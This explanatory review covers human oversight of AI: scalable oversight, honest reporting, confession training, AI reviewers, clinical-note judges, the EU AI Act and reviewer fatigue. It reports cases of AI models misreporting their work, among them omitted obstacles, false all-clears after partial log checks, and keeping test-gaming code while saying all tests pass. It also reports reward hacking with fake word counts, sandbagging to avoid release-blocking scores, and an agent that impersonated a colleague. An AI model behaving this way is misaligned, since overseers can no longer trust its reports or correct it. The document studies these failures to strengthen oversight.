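Trainers can also describe the kinds of questions a language model tends to get wrong. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. They then taught the participants about the model's strengths and weaknesses and asked about the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 participants became better at predicting when the model would fail.

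The study had no comparison group without teaching, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the questions twice. Participants also misapplied what they had learned. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, perhaps because they matched those questions to descriptions that didn't fit. In an earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, similar teaching did not help people and GPT-3.5 answer more questions correctly together. Someone who doesn't know anatomy can learn that a model is likely to be wrong about it and still not know the right answer.

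Better models may also have fewer error patterns to teach people. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school mathematics problems that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. They found five for GPT-3.5, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, and one for the stronger GPT-4o, which accounted for 11.2%. Someone who had learned that one pattern would have had no specific warning about nearly nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors. Grouping the problems differently might reveal more patterns, but trainers would have to find them and recheck them whenever the model changed.

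## Whether AI can expose AI errors

A person who answers first, slows down or has practised with failures still has to recognise the error. That may be impossible if the work is too difficult for them to judge, and impractical if there is more of it than they can read. In those cases, people may need AI to show them where AI has failed. Researchers use the terms "amplified oversight" and "scalable oversight" for using AI to help people judge AI work that they could not judge well unaided.

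People already do worse than AI at some kinds of checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people recruited online checked the facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini. They were right 75.1% of the time, while an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. Always choosing the correct judgement would therefore have raised the AI's accuracy by at most 8.9 points. Simply combining the judgements raised it by 0.4 points.

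The best argument for using AI to expose AI errors is that confirming an error is often much easier than finding it. A programmer reading thousands of lines of billing code might never think of refunds. If a second AI supplies checkable evidence, such as a charge and an equal refund that expose the error, the programmer can confirm it in seconds without having to trust that AI. If the second AI reports only that the function is wrong, or that it is fine, the programmer has another verdict but no better way to judge it.

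The agent that did the work can help people catch errors by reporting its own failures, or another AI can help by reviewing the work.

### What an honest completion report contains

An honest report covers what the agent did, what blocked it and what it did not check. Suppose, as before, that the billing agent cannot open the table of real charges and tests its function on invented ones. It should then report that:

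- it wrote the function and ran the supplied checks, all of which passed;
- it could not open the table of charges, so it used ten made-up charges instead;
- it did not test any refunds.

The last item is the most useful for catching a silent failure, because it shows the programmer where to look even if the agent has not detected that it handles refunds wrongly. A report with only the first item would be true but would hide both problems.

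### What current models leave out

OpenAI found omissions of this kind in two models it released in November 2026. According to its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

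*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the models' safety documentation, repeats OpenAI's description of the problem as a tendency to "omit known obstacles". Instructions could work partly because the model already knows about these obstacles. A model can follow an instruction to mention a missing file if it has noticed that the file is missing, but no instruction can make it report a mistake it hasn't recognised.

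Agents can also report on work they never looked at. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), models reviewed code from a team of other agents. Each teammate submitted its code with a log of its tests, and one had deleted log entries that would have revealed a forbidden change to the tests. In one run with sixteen teammates, Claude Opus 5.5 opened four logs and then described what "every" log contained.

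Wu and colleagues counted a false all-clear when a model opened only some of the logs, didn't report the deletion and still made a claim about all of them. For Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 together, the rate depended heavily on the size of the team:

| Teammates | False all-clears |
|---|---|
| 1 or 4 | 0% |
| 8 | 21% |
| 16 | 74% |

With sixteen teammates, Gemini 4 Argon gave a false all-clear in 6% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol opened all sixteen logs every time, so not all leading models fail this way. The failures occurred because the models stopped looking, much as people do when there is a lot to check. They could recognise the deletion, since in control runs they reported it whenever they opened the altered log. A list of the files the agent had opened would expose the problem at once, because it would show four logs instead of sixteen.

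An accurate report can also leave a failure in place. In another of Wu and colleagues' tests, a weaker model had cheated on a task or written a false record before the tested model took over. The leading models handled 81% of these takeovers properly, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. In 44 of 165 coding takeovers, the cheat was still in the final code. In one case, the earlier model had added a line that gave a wrong answer for one input so the code would pass a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 called the test a typo, kept the line and reported that all tests passed.

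Wu and colleagues then showed the new model exactly what its predecessor had changed. The predecessor's edits to a test file survived in 1 of 18 runs, down from 17. Code it had written to suit a faulty test survived in 16 of 24 runs, down from 22. The list of changes was checkable evidence in both cases, but it helped far more with the edited tests. One possible reason is that changing a test file is suspicious in itself, while the extra line of code looks wrong only to a reader who works out what the function should return.

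### Training models to confess

Training could make self-reports more honest. In ordinary training, a single reward covers everything about an answer, so an answer that discloses a shortcut may score worse than one that hides it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove that penalty.

After the model answers, a system message prompts it for a second output, the confession. In it, the model lists every instruction the answer should have followed, stated or implied, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a test can therefore keep the reward for its answer and earn more by admitting that it cheated.

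OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and gave it tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all responses, so the share of failures that the model didn't confess to depends on how often it failed. That share would be 11% if the model broke instructions in 40% of its responses, and 44% if it broke them in 10%.

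The scoring model can be fooled too, so a model might learn to write false confessions that score well. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty will usually be easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the scorer with a trick, so the trick scores higher on average. When the model is then asked to confess, a denial may again fool the scorer half of the time, but the model can instead show exactly how the trick worked. Honesty scores higher on average as long as the scorer accepts that account more than half of the time.

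OpenAI tested this argument by training a model with a weak scorer that was bad at counting words. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length. During training, the scorer became worse at judging whether the letters followed the instructions. The model's confessions became more accurate, although the same scorer graded them, and eventually the model admitted nearly all of its failures. The experiment supports the argument for failures that are easy to demonstrate, such as a wrong word count, but a flawed diagnosis may be much harder to prove.

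Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name the instruction it had broken, whereas before it had often said it was unsure. The confessions seemed to get worse on one test, which checks whether a model deliberately answers badly to avoid a score that would stop its release. In most of the cases behind this result, the model admitted that it had given wrong answers but not that it had done so to keep its score down.

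Almost all the failures to confess came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. This is the method's main weakness for someone checking the work, though OpenAI finds it reassuring because it suggests that the model was seldom trying to deceive. The billing agent that tested its function on invented charges knows that it did so and could confess, but the agent that mistakes refunds for cancellations would honestly report that it had followed every instruction. Barak and colleagues add that a model may confess truthfully to what people ask about but not to problems they didn't think to raise.

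Readers can check a problem that a model admits, but a clean confession gives them only the model's word that there was none. It could even do harm if it led people to check less, just as a clean report from the laboratory's AI could leave more hazards in place than no report at all. Barak and colleagues used another model to grade the confessions, so it remains unknown whether people who read them would catch more errors.

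### Evidence without a verdict

A separate AI reviewer might catch a mistake that the first AI missed. Two early versions of this idea were critic models, which point out flaws in another model's answer, and debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT, a critic model OpenAI described in 2024, did better than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. They conclude from other experiments that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't.

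Jain and colleagues tested which parts of a review help people and which mislead them. Their fact-checker broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict as final. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict.

On 280 of the 1,918 sentences, this confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, while the majority vote of the human raters was right on 71.3%. The researchers then had new groups of raters check the sentences on which the AI was less sure. Each group saw a different part of the AI's output or none of it. On the 280 sentences, raters were significantly more accurate only when they were shown search results with quoted evidence, without the AI's reasoning or verdict.

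| Shown to raters | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |

Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were even more accurate when the AI was right, at 86%. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters with no help, as did raters who saw a verdict with a confidence score. A verdict alone also lowered accuracy, but not significantly. Two opposing debate-style arguments neither helped nor hurt.

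This is the most direct support for separating evidence from verdicts, because the same AI supplied both. It fits Kim and colleagues' finding that links to sources made people more selective, while explanations made them more trusting. Shi and colleagues similarly found that raters corrected fewer of a model's errors when they had its candidate answers or worked-out steps.

Evidence without a verdict avoided the harm of a wrong verdict, but the experiment doesn't show that it helped people catch more of the AI's errors. Each sentence counted as either accurate or inaccurate, so people caught an error when they correctly rated a sentence the AI had misjudged. Evidence raised the share of errors they caught only from 61.5% to 64.0%, which could easily be chance. Most of the benefit came on sentences the AI had judged correctly.

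The benefit did not last into a later round, when the raters had more practice and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and the full output with verdicts and confidence made people less accurate. Practised raters may have been finding much the same evidence themselves.

Jain and colleagues also combined people and AI by accepting the AI's verdict on every sentence where its confidence was above 62% and using the raters' majority vote on the other 280. This got 89.3% of all sentences right with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who had the AI's evidence. Some of the two-point gain may come from practice, because the assisted ratings came later and some of the raters had probably done the task before.

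By their figures, the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences it was confident about, which nobody checked. The best combination left about 168 errors, so roughly three-quarters of the remaining errors were in those unchecked sentences, where better evidence for the raters could not have helped.

### Planted errors in psychology papers

A reviewer with broader coverage might find such errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and ran the papers through general AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The errors included altered statements and deletions, such as removing a sentence that explained how the main measurement was calculated.

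The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the errors, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven that none caught were all omissions. In one of these, Litvak had removed a paper's statements about preregistration (publishing a study's plan in advance) and about having reported every measure. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

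Pooling many AI reviewers helps less than their individual scores suggest. If the eleven systems in Litvak's results had missed errors independently, at their individual rates, all eleven would have missed about 1 error in 6,500. In fact, all eleven missed the same 7 in 100. Adding more systems of the same kind would probably not help much with those errors.

Litvak did not measure false alarms, which could be the larger problem. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning made 512 comments on the ten papers and found 71 planted errors. The eleven systems together made 3,641 comments, or 364 per paper, many of them presumably duplicates. Some of the comments that matched no planted error may have identified real flaws in the original papers. Someone has to spend time checking each comment before an editor knows whether it identifies a real problem.

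The score of 71 is also weak evidence of how many errors AI would find in ordinary papers. Litvak's first set of errors was too easy for the models, so Litvak made subtler ones. A different level of difficulty would have given a different score. Litvak used an AI model to match comments to the planted errors and only spot-checked the results. The models tested date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

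### Omissions in clinical notes

Omissions are a particular problem in medicine, where AI scribes draft notes from consultations. A common safeguard is an AI judge, a second model that checks the note against the transcript and flags problems. Fox and colleagues tested whether such judges detect omissions. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a correct and a flawed version. In 298 pairs, the flawed note lacked a fact established in the transcript, and in the other 202 it contained an added or altered statement.

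Fox and colleagues measured how often each judge scored the flawed note below the correct one, where guessing would give 50%. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 79% to 94% when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. When the judges were given one note at a time, as they would be in a clinic, none of the designs reliably flagged notes with omissions more often than correct ones.

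Rewording the instructions, taking votes among several judgements and optimising the prompt automatically changed how many notes judges flagged, but did not make them usefully better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones. In signal detection terms, these changes moved the threshold c but did little to raise d′, much as a general warning can do with people.

The question "Is anything missing?" gives an AI judge no text to examine. Detection of omissions improved when Fox and colleagues replaced it with a series of questions about specific text, in which the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version used separate steps for each fact, and another followed the same procedure in a single request.

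| | Notes with omissions flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single request | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both versions have a d′ of about 1.2, meaning they are about equally good at telling incomplete notes from complete ones. The single request catches more omissions mainly because it flags notes more readily. Both still miss most omissions and fail when the missing fact appears elsewhere in the note.

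In the version with separate steps, each flag names the missing fact, which is an advantage these rates don't measure. A physician can search the note for "penicillin allergy" in a few seconds, but with only a low overall score they would have to check the whole transcript. Among real notes from commercial scribes in which a panel had confirmed an omission, this version named the fact the panel had identified in three-quarters of the notes it flagged. Fox and colleagues did not test whether physicians make better corrections with these flags, so the benefit to physicians is still an inference.

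People may also be less prone to this weakness than AI judges, since the physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as factual errors. If people and AI judges miss different omissions, the two together could catch more than either alone.

### Who caught whose errors in X-ray experiments

People and AI agents caught different errors when they worked together at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments in which one scientist directed a team of agents that mapped how tiny rods pack together in a film. A lead agent gave tasks to specialised agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and drew live charts. The researchers kept every message and used an AI model to identify which person or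 agent had made each corrected error and which had caught it.

The lead agent introduced 45% to 61% of the errors and caught 41% to 48%, many of them its own. The scientist and the lead agent also caught errors that others had made:

| Share of all corrections | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist caught someone else's error | 18% | 8% | 18% |
| Lead agent caught someone else's error | 18% | 25% | 22% |

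In the second experiment, the specialised agents caught more than either, at 42%. The lead agent had less working memory for text in this experiment, and the system had to condense its record of events 21 times. The specialised agents often corrected what the lead agent said about their programs.

The agents caught the scientist's errors too, such as a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten. They generally worked from code, files and logs. The scientist more often noticed that a result made no physical sense, for instance when the analysis had fitted an orientation to data without a valid peak.

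These figures are shares of the errors that somebody caught. They leave out errors that everyone missed, so they are not catch rates. They also come from one scientist at one instrument. The tracing is imperfect, since human annotators who checked samples of the traced corrections and decisions confirmed between 62% and 86% of them.

In one case, a chart drawn by one AI agent helped a scientist catch an error that another agent had missed. The team had set the minimum distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. Another agent charted the positions the instrument had actually measured, without saying that anything was wrong, and the scientist saw that they still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The setting was correct in the configuration but had never taken effect. A third agent, responsible for choosing positions, then fixed the code.

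## What this means for human oversight

The scientist at Brookhaven had both the evidence and the knowledge to catch the agent's error. Organisations often put a person in charge of an AI without checking whether that person has either. A reviewer with the authority to approve the work is a safeguard against a particular kind of failure only if they would usually notice it in time to stop it.

### What Article 14 requires

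The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Under the current text, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must supply each system in a way that enables the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

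- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data face a stricter rule. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work. Separate confirmation keeps the reviewers from influencing each other, but the AI's match may still influence all of them.

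Article 14 does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). According to an online copy of the Act, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

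The preamble to the European Union's Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing the technical standards that companies would use to comply. It also explains a softer rule on staff training. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, but they must take measures to support that knowledge.

Being aware of automation bias is easier than resisting it. In one of the experiments on warnings, most participants noticed that the AI made errors but still often followed its wrong advice. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss how hard the Act's awareness requirement is to enforce. They also argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects how the design of a system and the context in which people use it cause the bias.

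### What a named reviewer does not establish

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways to check compliance with Article 14. An auditor could use a checklist to check, for example, whether the overseer knows about the tendency to trust AI too much, has had adequate training and has a stop button. Researchers could instead have overseers monitor the system for a set time, while recording whether the overseers detect its errors and override the right outputs.

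Even if a company ticked every item on that checklist for the programmer in the billing example, the programmer could still approve the function that ignores refunds. An experiment would expose the problem, but experiments are expensive, their results may not carry over to another workplace, and the company may have to repeat them when the AI or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest adding an experiment when the checklist gives unclear results. That seems insufficient for dangerous uses, because a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong.

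A reviewer's approval doesn't show how closely they looked, and some work gets no human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code changes in more than 2,000 public repositories from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. About 80% of the changes without traces of AI had a formal review by someone other than the author. The rate for AI-written changes was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it may come from a few prolific contributors rather than a general habit of merging AI code without review.

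### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewing makes even a capable reviewer worse at the job ("oversight degrades the overseer").

They argue that when people use agents, the same person is often both the user, who wants the task finished, and the overseer, who is supposed to stop the agent if something goes wrong. The agent produces plans and intermediate results faster than the person can read them, and it keeps asking for permission to continue. After many such requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The agent also does the work that used to keep their skills up, so they become less able to judge its work. Bainbridge made much the same point about plant operators in 1983. If developers then train agents on these approvals, they reward output that is easy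 to approve, as happened in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

The evidence for lost skill is the weakest part of the argument. Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment and rely on other studies that link sustained AI use to weaker critical thinking and less vigilance. One found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Another found that experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. The essay study doesn't show that anyone became worse at catching errors, and the developers may have taken these shortcuts to save time.

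Researchers could test directly whether practice preserves the ability to catch errors by following two groups of reviewers for several months. One group would always work with agents, and the other would regularly do some of the work unaided. If practice helps, the second group should catch more planted errors at the end, even if the two groups started out equal.

Mitchell and colleagues propose that developers have overseers record their own view before seeing the agent's, and require explicit verification before consequential actions. Agents could present a finished unit of work for review instead of interrupting at every step. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks, and have them work without AI regularly. Employers should also stop rewarding reviewers for volume, and avoid giving oversight to anyone who benefits when the output is approved.

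Support for these proposals is uneven. Recording a view first had mixed results in the experiments described earlier. Breaks and rotation have the advantage of not relying on tired reviewers to notice that they are tired.

Employers could also track whether reviewers spend less time on each item or disagree with the agent less often. Fewer disagreements could mean the reviewer is getting tired or the agent is improving. Planted errors help tell these apart, because the employer knows how many there are however much the agent improves. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people have a reason to game it.

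They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent acts, and the user has to follow a plan as it unfolds. The reply is convincing for agents that people supervise live, but less so for an agent that hands over finished code, which a reviewer can read at any pace.

### When average gains outweigh missed errors

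A manager could accept that AI makes people worse at catching its mistakes and still prefer a team that uses it. Suppose a team handles 1,000 cases, and the AI is right on 900 of them. With its advice, the team gets 45 more of those 900 right than it would alone, and 20 fewer of the other 100. If every mistake costs $100, the advice saves $4,500 and loses $2,000, for a net gain of $2,500. But if one of the 20 extra mistakes costs $100,000, the net result is a loss of more than $97,000.

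Average gains are therefore a good guide when errors are small, numerous and reversible, and catastrophic ones are very rare. But people can only reverse errors they find, so a silent failure may be permanent even if it could have been reversed. Small errors can also add up if they always fall on the same people. For example, the faulty billing function would overcharge every member who had a refund.

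The cost of a missed error also affects whether human review is worthwhile. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) simulates an environmental AI system that passes some cases to a person. When a miss cost 5 units, the system with review had a slightly higher overall cost than full automation (0.275 against 0.268). Review reduced the overall cost by 19.2% when a miss cost 10 units, and by 78.4% when it cost 100.

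To improve overall accuracy, the reviewer in that simulation also had to be more accurate than the AI on the cases the AI referred to them, which the AI alone got right 93% of the time. A reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides workplace evidence that AI output can rise without more visible problems. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling each engineer's accepted pull requests (proposed code changes). The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, while the share of changes that reverted earlier ones fell slightly.

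Reversions include only errors that someone noticed and chose to undo, and human review at this company declined. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

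An invented example shows how a steady reversion rate could hide a decline in quality:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Changes with a serious error | 40 (4%) | 120 (6%) |
| Share of those errors noticed and reverted | one half | one third |
| Reversions | 20 (2%) | 40 (2%) |
| Errors that remain | 20 | 80 |

Nothing in the company's data shows that this happened. He and colleagues read their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that tracking reversions misses defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code. They estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold and all pull requests 1.8-fold. They could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code.

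### How to measure what reviewers catch

Planted errors would have shown whether the company's reviewers were still catching mistakes. Yin and colleagues proposed using them as a basis for paying overseers, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of duties or retraining. A break is a minor step, but an employer needs far more evidence to conclude that someone can't do the job. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors has a measured catch rate of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 85%. If a department catches 140 of 200, the rate is the same but the interval narrows to between 63% and 76%.

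An organisation can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones escape:

real errors in total ≈ real errors found ÷ catch rate for planted errors

If reviewers find 30 real errors and catch 60% of the planted ones, there were probably about 50 real errors, and the reviewers missed 20. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If reviewers catch only 30% of the real errors, there were about 100, and they missed 70. An organisation can reduce this mismatch by basing its planted errors on failures from its own work, including omissions.

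Measuring oversight also requires separate results for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. Joint Activity Testing, the method behind the nursing experiment, tests people and AI together on realistic cases where the AI performs well, moderately and badly, and reports each level separately. Morey, Rayo and Woods, who developed the method, recommend it in an essay for AI Frontiers. They write that every AI tool they tested this way had looked impressive on its own, and that they found significant vulnerabilities in every test. They have an interest in the method's success, but the nursing results show why an average isn't enough, since the harm from misleading predictions was greater than the benefit from good ones.

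Morey, Rayo and Woods warn against simply patching each failure that a test reveals, because no test covers every situation and a patch can introduce new faults. They prefer to use the results to help people recognise and recover from unexpected failures. The method is slower and more expensive than testing an AI alone and requires expertise in studying people. It also doesn't show how often the AI will perform badly in use, so an organisation needs other data to estimate the total harm.

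### Two standards of success

Any test of oversight needs a pass mark. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight succeeds if the person and AI together either do better than the AI alone or do no worse than the unaided person. A team can meet one standard and fail the other, as these invented scores show:

| AI performance | AI alone | Person alone | Together | Better than the AI? | No worse than the person? |
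|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 95% | 80% | 90% | No | Yes |
| Mediocre | 75% | 80% | 82% | Yes | Yes |
| Poor | 40% | 80% | 60% | Yes | No |

If the AI performs well on 80% of cases, moderately on 15% and poorly on 5%, the team averages about 87%. That is well above the unaided person's 80%, but someone who looks only at the average would miss the 20-point loss when the AI performs poorly.

Each standard suits a different decision. An organisation deciding whether to keep a person in the process should ask whether the team beats the AI alone. One deciding whether to give its staff an AI should ask whether the team does at least as well as the staff did before. A reviewer can beat a failing AI and still be a poor safeguard. If every answer from the AI is wrong, correcting one in ten is enough to beat it. In Schlicker and colleagues' own experiment, participants did better than the AI after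 it deteriorated, but worse than unaided people.

### How much review a target requires

Two AI systems with the same accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system answered and stated its confidence. The researchers used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold below which answers would go to a person, and the other half to test it.

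On the first half, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time without review and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To meet a 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of its answers to a person, while Sonnet 5 had to send only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones more reliably. It was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% expected by chance.

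The reliability of the whole arrangement is

share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy of review

This gives about 86% for Sonnet 5 (0.704 × 0.84 + 0.296 × 0.90) and about 83% for GPT-5.4 (0.608 × 0.78 + 0.392 × 0.90). Both figures exceed 76% because the researchers required a margin for statistical uncertainty. Even with Sonnet 5, about 11% of all answers would be wrong and never reach a reviewer.

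Chatrath and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. If reviewers are right only 80% of the time, GPT-5.4 needs review on 68.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 41.6%. The exact gap in review needed between two systems also depends partly on chance, because the possible review thresholds are limited to the confidence levels each system states. Qwen-3.7-Plus needed nearly twice as much review as MiniMax-M3, although the two were equally accurate alone and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to whether it was right.

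The study also calculates how accurate the reviewers have to be. With the original thresholds, Sonnet 5 still meets the target if reviewers are right at least 68% of the time; for GPT-5.4, they must be right at least 81% of the time. A hospital could test whether its clinicians reach such a figure on the low-confidence cases they would receive. The test should show them the AI's answer if they will see it at work.

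### Designing for errors people can catch

A report that all checks passed should also list the requirements those checks did not cover. In one experiment, code reviewers found far more flaws when they knew what kind to look for, and a list of untested requirements would give them a similar clue. The experiment did not test such a list, and a list with fifty entries would probably be no more useful than a long log. Comparing the tests with the written requirements would keep the list short.

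Someone who can see many cases should be responsible for detecting when an AI's performance deteriorates. Few participants in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment noticed when it did. The researchers suggest that hospitals and developers use tools to track shifts in how common a condition appears to be and in results for different patient groups. If an AI normally labels 8% of heart recordings abnormal and the figure drops to 4%, a hospital can investigate before it knows which answers are wrong. Such a tool would miss an AI whose false alarms and missed cases rose by the same amount, so hospitals would still need to check a sample of answers.

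Review also has to happen when the error is detectable, which may be long before the work is finished. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The error typically entered about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. These findings are less certain because an AI model did the analysis and evidence is easier to recognise once the outcome is known. Still, they suggest that a reviewer who sees only the final answer may miss evidence that was available much earlier.

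Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Alex up, sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Asking a person to approve each of those turns would invite the inattention that Mitchell and colleagues describe. A single request for approval before the agent renamed its account would have shown the reviewer the mistake before it did any harm.
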